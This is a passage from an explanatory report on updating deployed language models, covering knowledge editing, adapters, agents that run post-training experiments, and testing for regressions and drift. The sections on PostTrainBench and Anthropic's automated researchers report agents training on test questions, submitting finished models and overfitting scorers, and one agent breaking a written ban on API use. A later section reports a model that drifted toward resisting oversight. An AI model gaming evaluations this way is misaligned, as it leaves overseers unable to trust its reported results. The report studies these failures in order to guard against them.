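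Newer methods can handle many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied editors that remain stable over 20,000 edits. These editors keep running averages of the signals behind earlier edits and use them to rescale each new edit. This rescaling keeps the editors from collapsing and lets early edits make later ones more reliable. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that its model did about as well on most general tests after 10,000 edits as before.

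I would still be cautious about using them in a product. HiEdit's edits came from ZsRE, a question set. Yang and colleagues found that older methods' average success on ZsRE fell from 96% to 44% under realistic conditions. Editing may also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions before it weakens its general knowledge. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested how well one Llama model used edited facts under varied instructions. With a new editing method, the score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. For most facts that change, it is easier to put the current version in the model's context.

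### Serving one model or many

Adapters make it affordable to give each customer different weights, though sharing one model is still cheaper. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-8B has 43.6 million weights, which take up 87 megabytes at two bytes each, while a full copy of the model takes 16 gigabytes. Adapters for 1,000 customers need 87 gigabytes, plus one shared copy of the model. Full copies for the same customers need 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 80-gigabyte chips.

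Full copies also lose the savings from batching, because a customer who sends a few requests an hour can't fill a batch. With adapters, the server can process everyone's requests through *W* together and add each customer's *BA*. Common serving software already supports this. T-Tech had the more expensive arrangement before its merge. Its chips were split among many models because each team had picked its own, new ones arrived every quarter, and the company couldn't retire the old ones.

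Adapters cause a larger problem when the shared model changes. A customer's *BA* was trained to correct the old *W* and may do something different when added to a new one, so the company has to retrain and retest every adapter. If each run cost $3.50, as in Pioneer Agent's case study, rebuilding 1,000 adapters would cost $3,500 per release, or about $1.3 million a year with daily releases. The company would also have to keep every customer's training data, which some customers won't allow. Written memory avoids most of these problems because a new model can read the old notes. Keeping customers' details in text therefore makes more sense the more often a company updates its shared model.

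### Matching the update to the failure

A reasonable rule is to start with the lightest update that can teach the model what it needs to learn and reach everyone who needs it, then use a heavier one if tests show the lighter one failed.

| Failure | Start with | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know one customer's preferences | Written memory | An adapter for that customer |
| A fact has changed | Current text in the context | Retraining, if a whole area is out of date |
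| A harmful behaviour needs to stop today | A new prompt or the previous version | Retraining with a corrected reward |
| The model has a bad habit on tasks that software can check | Reinforcement learning with a low-rank adapter | Reinforcement learning on all the weights |
| The model loses its way in a long procedure | Written instructions for each step | Full fine-tuning |
| Training for one skill damages another | Separate runs and a merge | Joint training with a larger budget |
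| The model lacks knowledge of a whole field | Continued pretraining on texts from that field, then post-training | A new pretraining run |
| Many small updates have worn down old abilities | A merge with an earlier version | A new post-training run from the base |

The invoice failure belongs in the fourth row. A warning in the prompt might fix it sooner, but the model would have to process that warning on every request. At T-Tech's volume, a 200-token warning would add 23 billion tokens a month. Prompt changes therefore suit urgent fixes that training can later replace.

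Many failures need a combination of updates, and the best order is hard to guess. *LaMDAgent* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2025) used an AI agent to try different sequences of fine-tuning, preference tuning and merging. The agent raised tool-use accuracy by nine points without making the model worse at following instructions, and it found effective sequences that people designing pipelines by hand had overlooked.

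## Letting AI agents run the training experiments

LaMDAgent chose from a short list of training operations that its designers had written in advance. General coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, can now work without such a list. Given a model, a goal and a computer, they find data, write the training program and run it. An experiment has seven steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about why the model fails, for example that it knows the answers but writes them in the wrong format.
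2. Find or generate examples that should fix this.
3. Write the training code.
4. Run it, ideally on a small sample first.
5. Read the results, including the loss curve and some of the model's actual answers.
6. Keep the new checkpoint if it beats the best one so far, and otherwise discard it.
7. Record the attempt, so that later experiments don't repeat it.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of one agent's run. Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach the base version of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to write Python functions. It first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for a dataset, wrote a LoRA training script, and added a filter to remove examples containing any of more than 70 function names from the test. Finally, it started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken nearly 15 hours and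 exceeded the time limit.

The job hit a time limit when it was 38% complete, leaving the agent just under four hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file, and reached a score of 28.7%. A last run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's model cost $4.62 in fees. The agent recovered competently, but it spent more than half its time on a job that a short timing test would have ruled out.

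### PostTrainBench

That run was part of a benchmark in which agents post-train four base models for seven tests, with a separate task for each of the 28 model-test pairs. The models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) have between 1.7 and 4 billion weights. For each pair, the agent gets ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, with internet access but no starter code, data or settings. It may use any training method, but it must not train on the test questions, change the scoring software or start from a different model. An AI judge then checks each run for violations, and any run that broke the rules gets the base model's score.

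The benchmark compares the results with the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which their developers post-trained for general use. It weights each test *i* by

w_i ∝ 1 / (official score_i − untrained score_i)

so closing the whole gap on any one test adds the same amount to the average, about 6.2 points. The best agent in the first published results was Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Untrained | Untrained, with solved examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official version |
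|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
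| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Much of the agent's gain comes from fixing answer format. The untrained models score 8.5% on the science test, where guessing would give 25%, because they often fail to answer in the required form. Giving them solved examples in the prompt, without the usual chat formatting, raises their average across all the tests to 18.1. The models trained by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged five points more, but that whole lead comes from the function-calling test, which measures whether a model can write a correct request to a software tool. On the other six tests taken together, the models it trained for up to ten hours scored slightly lower than the untrained models given solved examples.

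Agents beat the official versions of models in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. On the same test, an agent trained SmolLM3-3B to score 91%, compared with 84% for the official version. In a third case, an agent-trained Gemma-3-4B scored 33% on the science test and the official version scored 31%, a difference of about nine questions.

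The developers used far more computing power than the agents, often thousands of chip-hours, but their job was also harder because each official version is a single model that has to chat, write code, answer safely and handle many languages. An agent's average score comes from seven specialized models per base model, and these aren't tested on other tasks. The model trained for function calling, for example, isn't checked to see if it can still do arithmetic.

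More time did not always help the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and several agents ended their runs after two or three. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents still often stopped before the tenth hour.

Later models do much better. The best agent in the conference version of *PostTrainBench* scores 27.9. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists newer results from the benchmark's leaderboard and developers' reports, along with its own runs of several models on a weaker chip with extra tools.

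| Model running the experiments | Leaderboard or developer's report | Gao and colleagues' own test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | |
| GLM-5.2 | | 29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | | 36.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 closes 60% of the gap between the untrained and official models, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash closes 66%. The table leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so today's best agents probably score higher.

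The benchmark's rules have also changed. Version 1.1, from July 2026, hardened it against reward hacking, and version 1.2, from September, has a separate judge for how agents use outside models through an API. Neither version prohibits distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, if the agent runs the stronger model locally. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger model as a teacher in 10 runs and GLM-5.2 did in two, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Gao and colleagues point out that this is a relatively simple way to raise a score. It would also help a company improve its cheap models, but not its best model, which has no stronger one to learn from.

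Rank and colleagues had expected agents to score about 30 fairly easily by teaching models the answer format, but to need distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods to get much higher. The best scores are only just above that level.

### Cheating in unattended runs

In the first results, an AI audit of the newer agents raised 23 flags for training on test material, across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions and trained on them directly. Others copied questions into data they labelled synthetic, in one case after renaming the functions. One agent repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead.

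Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents find more ways to cheat, but the pattern is weak because second-placed Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. The function-calling record of 89% also needs some caution, because GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent that set it, often trained on a public file labelled "train" that actually held the test questions. It did so with three of the four base models, apparently by mistake. Flagged runs lose their scores, so the 89% must have come from a run that the judge passed, but the judge can miss violations.

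Even a modest rate of cheating would cause trouble in a pipeline that nobody watches. If an agent cheats by training on the test data in one run in seven, independently each time, and a company runs 20 experiments a night, at least one experiment will be contaminated on 95% of nights. Because this cheating raises the test score, a pipeline that promotes the highest-scoring checkpoint will tend to pick a contaminated one.

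Written prohibitions are not enough to prevent this. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API. After several hours of failed training, it used the API to generate data anyway. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the agent's context. An API key that worked only with the scoring program would have stopped the agent even without the instruction in its context.

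One of the flagged tactics is harder to rule out because it closely resembles legitimate retraining. Claude Opus 4.6 studied which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. A retraining pipeline is supposed to do this with failures from deployment, but it is cheating when the failures come from the test used to evaluate the model. A company therefore needs at least one set of tests that the agent can't read or query, and should base its release decision on that set.

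### Better tools or better training for the agent

The software around a model affects how well the model runs experiments. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 with OpenAI's own agent software and 7.7 with OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve this software by writing down what experienced engineers do. They had seen agents lose time to routine errors, such as using the wrong conversation format for a model.

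AutoTrainess gives the agent procedures and scripts for preparing data, training, evaluating, and planning with a log. The agent must check that its training examples match the test's format before it trains, and do a small trial before a full run. After each evaluation, it reads 15 randomly chosen answers and decides whether the main faults come from the data, the training, or the prompt format. It then logs the reason for the experiment, the settings, the result, and the next step.

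On PostTrainBench, this raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2 to 26.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1 to 19.6. GPT-5.4's gain is not much larger than chance variation, since its scores in Rank and colleagues' tests had a standard deviation of 2.4 between repeated runs. Yu and colleagues also removed one part at a time when training Qwen3-4B. Without the log and planning, the agent trained and evaluated only 30 checkpoints instead of 111, and kept two improvements instead of seven. Without the training scripts, it scored 20.2, below the 26.7 it got with no special tools. Either the remaining parts work badly without the scripts, or the scores are too noisy to rank the parts.

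Gao and colleagues trained the skill into the agent's weights instead. Their pipeline searched three years of conference papers and a public evaluation platform for tests that an agent could train a model to pass. It found 547 candidates, got 315 test setups working, and kept 281 after removing those that were unreliable or didn't separate a strong model from a weak one. Frontier models then ran training experiments on these tasks. Gao and colleagues discarded sessions that showed bad habits or cheating, or that produced no measurable improvement, and trained two open Qwen models to imitate the remaining 324.

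The larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench, above GPT-5.5's 27.8 under the same conditions. The smaller model rose from 7.7 to 16.5. Before this training, the larger model completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations, and afterwards it did so in all of them. Its experiments also became more productive. About 35% improved on the best result so far, compared with 21% of GPT-5.5's and 49% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

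The model's score depended heavily on which sessions it was trained to imitate. Gao and colleagues compared filters on a shorter version of the benchmark that OpenAI introduced in its documentation for GPT-5.6. The model scored 26.1 when they kept every session with a good result, 30.7 when they kept every session with good working habits, and 53.3 when they required both. A good result alone is evidently a poor guide to which sessions are worth imitating, perhaps because bad procedures sometimes produce good results by luck.

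An agent trained this way also lacks skills that are missing from its examples. The sessions contained no distillation, and the new agent did badly on creative writing, where distillation helps most. Sessions on hard maths rarely produced an improvement, so the filter removed them, and the agent got no credit for competition maths on the shorter benchmark. Gao and colleagues also downloaded datasets in advance, including ones that earlier agents had used, which made the search for data easier for every model they tested. They have not yet used the trained agent to train its successor.

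### Where agents struggle with reinforcement learning

In Rank and colleagues' runs, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 used it in 3%, always after supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning is quicker to set up than reinforcement learning, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that it tends to do more damage to a model's existing abilities. PostTrainBench can't measure that damage because it scores each trained model on only one test.

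In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, Chen, Yang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning more directly. Their six tasks range from training on a fixed set of questions to online training, where the agent must build a system that lets a model act in an environment and learn from its attempts. The best result came on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. An agent raised the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28 by training it to imitate examples and then applying GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

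On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, the gain was 2.75 points, which is within the noise. Web research is probably harder because each attempt is long and partly right answers give little guidance, whereas a simulated chore either gets done or doesn't. With the same agent software, the improvement on interactive tasks ranged from almost nothing to 78 points depending on the model running it. Supervised methods usually did best within the fixed budgets, and ALFWorld was the only task where online reinforcement learning produced the best final result.

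These results suggest that agents will automate fine-tuning faster than reinforcement learning. A company could already let an agent assemble examples and fine-tune an adapter. Reinforcement learning, which now takes up much of post-training, has more parts that can fail without an obvious error, so agents would need to start with a working system and a good verifier.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

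The agents described so far mostly apply known methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether agents could invent better ones. They chose the alignment research problem of how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is weaker. This is a proxy for the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

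In the main experiment, a model with half a billion weights judged which of two chat answers was better, and was often wrong. A model with four billion weights had to learn from those judgments without seeing the correct ones. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

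Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum and exchanging code. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. One of their simpler methods scored 0.68. It trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them with smaller training steps.

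The comparison overstates the agents' advantage as researchers. The two people were adapting old methods, and at eight hours a day each they would have put in about 112 hours. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some also tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best, or worked out the correct labels for uncertain examples from small changes in the score. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked the old ones, new ones appeared. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

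As a fairer test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to maths and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on maths but failed on code, where it depended on an ability the student lacked.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method, which had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects them. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the large model's own judgments badly, and they didn't try the obvious alternatives. The failure shows that a score of 0.78 on a small model is weak evidence that a method will work on a large one, though a single attempt can't rule out that such methods transfer.

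In the project, giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction also led to faster progress and a higher final score, because undirected agents soon converged on a few ideas. A fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing made results worse because it led agents to run full experiments before they had checked the idea in a smaller test.

AutoTrainess seems to show the opposite, because its agents did better with set procedures. The two findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what kind of help the agents got. Wen and colleagues also supplied working code for training and scoring, but left the order of the research open. Their finding also comes from development runs, and they did not confirm it at full scale. A sensible arrangement would standardise the parts where variation only causes errors, such as file formats and evaluation, and let the agent choose what to try next.

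### From ten-hour runs to frontier models

A PostTrainBench run uses up to about $30 of chip time, so the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning would pay for about 87,000 runs at that price. At GPT-5.5's success rate, an agent needs about five experiments for each improvement. Five experiments would cost at most about $150 on PostTrainBench and $13 million at Xiaomi's price. A company would therefore have its agents search on small models and apply only the best ideas to the large one, the step that failed on Claude Sonnet 4. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming less accessible because of the resources it needs. Outside researchers will therefore find it hard to test agents at the scale that matters most.

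Frontier post-training also has to balance conflicting goals, as T-Tech found with its three rewards. An agent whose only target is a function-calling score has no reason to check whether its model has started inventing facts. A combined score could cover more goals, but whoever set its weights would have to decide how much politeness to give up for a gain in coding, and the agent would exploit whatever the score left out.

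The benchmark also starts from base models that can barely answer in the right format, so large gains are easy to find. A deployed model has already been through months of post-training, so its remaining faults are rarer, and fixing them must not disrupt the thousands of behaviours that already work.

The small benchmarks are better evidence about routine updates than about building a new frontier model. A retraining cycle often needs a narrow repair to one cluster of failures, using an adapter and a test that software can score. Agents have done best on this kind of work, as with function calling and Pioneer Agent's cheap repairs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no to the broader question in its title. These results are compatible because an agent can make many useful repairs without being able to decide what the next model should be good at.

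Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't overfit. A company whose agents retrained its model overnight would face the same bottleneck every morning, when it would have to decide whether any of the promising checkpoints was safe to release.

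## Testing each update for regressions and drift

When an agent retrains a model overnight, the new checkpoint may fix the invoice problem but break something else. The fix is easier to confirm because the company knows where to look. A regression, meaning something an earlier version did well and the new one does worse, can appear in any of the thousands of tasks people use the model for.

### The release test

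A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Staff run a fixed suite of tests on the new version, the version in use, and an older reference version that has passed a full review. The suite covers abilities, safety and habits such as flattery, and includes failures that the company has already fixed once.
2. They also run newly written tests. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends using both kinds. The fixed suite makes versions comparable over time, and the new tests show whether the model has merely learned the fixed ones.
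3. People who know the model well spend time using it.
4. The company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their results with everyone else's.
5. It extends the release in stages, with a rule for going back to the previous version.

Staff should write the rollback rule before they see any results. It should state which measurements matter, how far each may fall, and who can order a rollback at night or on a weekend.

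Alongside scores, *RADE* tracks how often two consecutive versions handle the same request differently:

D = P( g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x) )

where g_t(x) is the type of response that version *t* gives to request *x*, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A difference isn't necessarily a fault, but it tells staff which requests to read. D stays at zero if both versions answer and only the new answer is wrong, so the company needs tests of correctness as well.

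### Why a better average can hide broken tasks

Suppose a company runs the same 1,000 tasks on both versions.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

An update could raise the average score on 1,000 tasks from 90% to 91% and still cause 30 tasks that used to work to fail. Customers who rely on one of those 30 tasks will find the product worse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined such failures as negative flips for image classifiers and measures them as a share of all cases, which is 3% in this example.

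Real updates cause many of these flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates of small open models, all of which raised average accuracy. One task was to write a function that counts collisions when *n* cars drive each way along a road. Qwen2.5 correctly returned *n* × *n*, but the newer Qwen3 returned *n*(*n* − 1)/2. In each of the five updates between models of similar strength, the new model failed at least 8% of the problems from the same programming set that the old model had solved.

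Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers would break. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, but no single signal worked for every task and update. They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because rerouting also loses some of the new model's improvements.

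Some flips happen by chance. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon ran an unchanged Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions, and 1.3% of the results flipped because of tiny rounding differences. Running it on different chips or software flipped up to 2.8%. In the example above, 13 to 28 of the 70 flips could be noise, so software should rerun the 30 broken tasks several times before anyone investigates them.

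### How many tests an update needs

Suppose the old version gets 90% right, and the company wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 89%. If each version answers its own random sample of questions, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

questions. Here *p* is 0.9 and δ is the fall, 0.01. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The answer is about 14,000 questions per version.

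Giving both versions the same questions is much more efficient. Kübler and colleagues recommend a form of McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the two versions agree and compares the number of negative flips with the number of positive ones. If the versions are equally good, each flip is like a coin toss. The number of questions needed is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ²

where *f* is the share of questions that flip.

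| Fall to detect | Separate questions for each version | Same questions, 5% flip | Same questions, 10% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,500 | 980 | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 14,000 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 0.5 points | 56,000 | 16,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.2 points | 350,000 | 98,000 | 200,000 |

In the earlier example, 40 tasks improved and 30 broke. Seventy fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than a quarter of the time, so the one-point gain may be luck.

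Kübler and colleagues confirmed a fall of only 0.3 points with about 20,000 questions. To reduce the number of questions needed, they ran the old model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions on which its result never changed. This removed almost half of a 12,000-question set but kept more than 85% of the flips. They tested compressed versions of a model, though, and retraining may cause errors on questions the old model had always answered correctly.

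Running many separate tests also produces false alarms. With 200 tests and a 5% threshold, about 10 will fail even if nothing has changed. A company that blocked every update with a failed test would release almost nothing. It could repeat each failed test with new questions, which would cut the expected false alarms to one every two updates. Or it could set a threshold of 0.025% for each test, but it would then need about 2.6 times as many questions to detect regressions as reliably.

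A trial on live traffic provides far more data if the product has many users. The earlier detector has a 1% false-positive rate. If a failure occurs in 0.05% of conversations, a company using that detector needs about 400,000 conversations with the new version to have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled. OpenAI could collect those within a day from 1% of ChatGPT's users. A company whose product has 50,000 conversations a day would need more than five months if it gave the new version to 5% of its users.

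### Measuring behaviour

Changes in a model's character are harder to test than changes in its accuracy. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) borrows the laboratory practice of checking a scale by weighing the same object twice. He first compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. He then fine-tunes the model on training sets with increasing shares of subtly harmful medical advice to find how small a shift the test can detect. With a few hundred questions, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

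In an early run that covered seven traits, the overall score did not change, but the model had clearly become more self-interested and less willing to accept human oversight. A company that watched only the overall score would have missed this, so companies should set a limit for each trait.

One of Kaplan's two models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share of harmful examples rose. Many products shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a company should test both settings. Kaplan's models were small and deliberately damaged, and ordinary updates may cause less drift or drift of another kind.

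### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered the same questions.

| GPT-4's results | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Said correctly whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% |
| Wrote code that ran and passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
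| The same code after removing any text that wasn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Gave an opinion when a survey asked for one | 98% | 22% |
| Answered questions that needed several sources | 1% | 38% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 87% | 82% |

Many people took the first version of the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The June model had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. The first version of the study had also asked only about prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "not prime".

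The figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, which answers part of this criticism. Half of its test numbers are prime, so always answering "prime" would score 50%, and the March model scored 84%. The two results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors. The March model could rule out 16,450 because it is even, but may have guessed on harder cases. The June model usually did not follow the instruction to work step by step and replied with a single word.

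The revised code results support the critics, since the June version wrote more correct programs. Zou, a co-author of the study, also said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was hard to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

But a change in behaviour can do as much harm as a loss of ability, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen its success rate fall by four-fifths, though a line or two of code to remove the formatting marks would have fixed the problem. A release test should therefore score the output both as delivered and after cleaning. The first score shows how well the output will work in customers' software, and comparing the two shows whether a problem lies in the format or the substance.

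### Failures that the tests missed

The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, went through most of the steps above. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had reacted positively. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

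A larger trial would probably not have helped, because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up ratings that training had just started to reward. The trial needed a measure that training had not optimized, such as a judge's rating of whether the model agreed with false statements.

OpenAI had also tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

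Quality can also fall when a model's weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in August and September 2025 in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts, another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes discarded the most probable next word. The first fault began on 5 August, when it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and at its peak two days later it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

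Anthropic's tests missed the misrouting partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The problem was also hard to detect in an average. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average success rate by 0.16 points, which would take more than 100,000 questions to detect. Users sent to the wrong servers noticed the problem much more, because their later messages usually went to the same servers. Anthropic now runs tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

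A similar problem followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in March and April to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to save time | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
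| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The changes overlapped and affected different users, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the instruction about short replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. Staff later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

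The bug had passed both human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its AI reviewer with enough context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may catch more of these faults before release.

### What frequent updates cost users

Companies that build on a model write prompts and software that depend on how it behaves, so each update can break them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that these companies write down what they need from the model, such as valid data files every time, and reject any version that fails. The researchers tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Login and database code mostly kept working, but requests for structured data often failed. One model wrapped its output in an extra layer, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The trial was small and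 manual, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

A customer can avoid many unexpected changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of the newest version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) surveyed nine model providers. All had versioned names, but only five documented snapshots that a customer could pin, and two published which snapshot each general name currently points to. One general name, "deepseek-chat", covered ten releases in nineteen months.

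A model's behaviour can change greatly while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responds over long conversations with users who may be delusional. When another group ran the test in August 2025, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one. In the paper's own run in October, under the same model name, the ratio was roughly reversed. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups ran the test.

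Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not the servers that run it, so it would not have protected customers from Anthropic's server faults in 2025. Abraham and Bucknall also found no provider that let outsiders verify that they were getting the model described in its safety report. Customers can still detect changes cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested the probabilities of a single token from 189 services every hour, which costs about 14 cents a year per service. Its results suggest that undisclosed changes are common, but the method doesn't show whether a change made the model better or worse.

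Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* commits the company to at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, down from at least six months in an older version of the page. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows about two months' notice for one coding model, three for a version of GPT-4o, and six for some image models.

Daily releases would strain this system. If every release could be pinned for 60 days, the provider would have to keep 60 versions running, which would be very expensive unless they were adapters on a shared base. A customer who needs a week to test a version could not keep up. A provider could instead offer a daily version alongside a stable one that changes every few months. Customers on the stable version would test less often, but they would get months of changes at once and have more trouble working out which change broke their software.

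### Small updates and slow drift

Small, frequent updates make sudden regressions easier to trace and undo. Each update contains few changes, so staff have fewer possible causes to check and lose little by reverting to the previous version. Even if a fault appeared somewhere in the last 100 versions, staff could find the version that introduced it in at most seven tests by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range.

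This assumes that staff notice the fault and that a single update caused it. Anthropic took between 4 and 34 days to undo its three changes in 2026. A company releasing one update a day could build a month of versions on top of a faulty one in that time. The GPT-4o update shows that changes that pass tests individually can still fail when combined, and this could also happen with changes released a day apart.

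A model can change considerably even when its average score rises only slightly. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, when the overall improvement was smaller. It compared separate releases such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, so the pattern may not hold for daily repairs to one model.

Comparing each weekly update only with the previous version can miss slow drift. Suppose accuracy falls by 0.2 points a week, or about 10 points a year. If both versions answer the same 3,900 questions and 5% of the answers switch between right and wrong, the test has only an 8% chance of detecting that week's drop. Measured against a fixed reference version, the loss reaches one point after five weeks, which the test has an 80% chance of detecting. After ten weeks, the test is almost certain to detect it.

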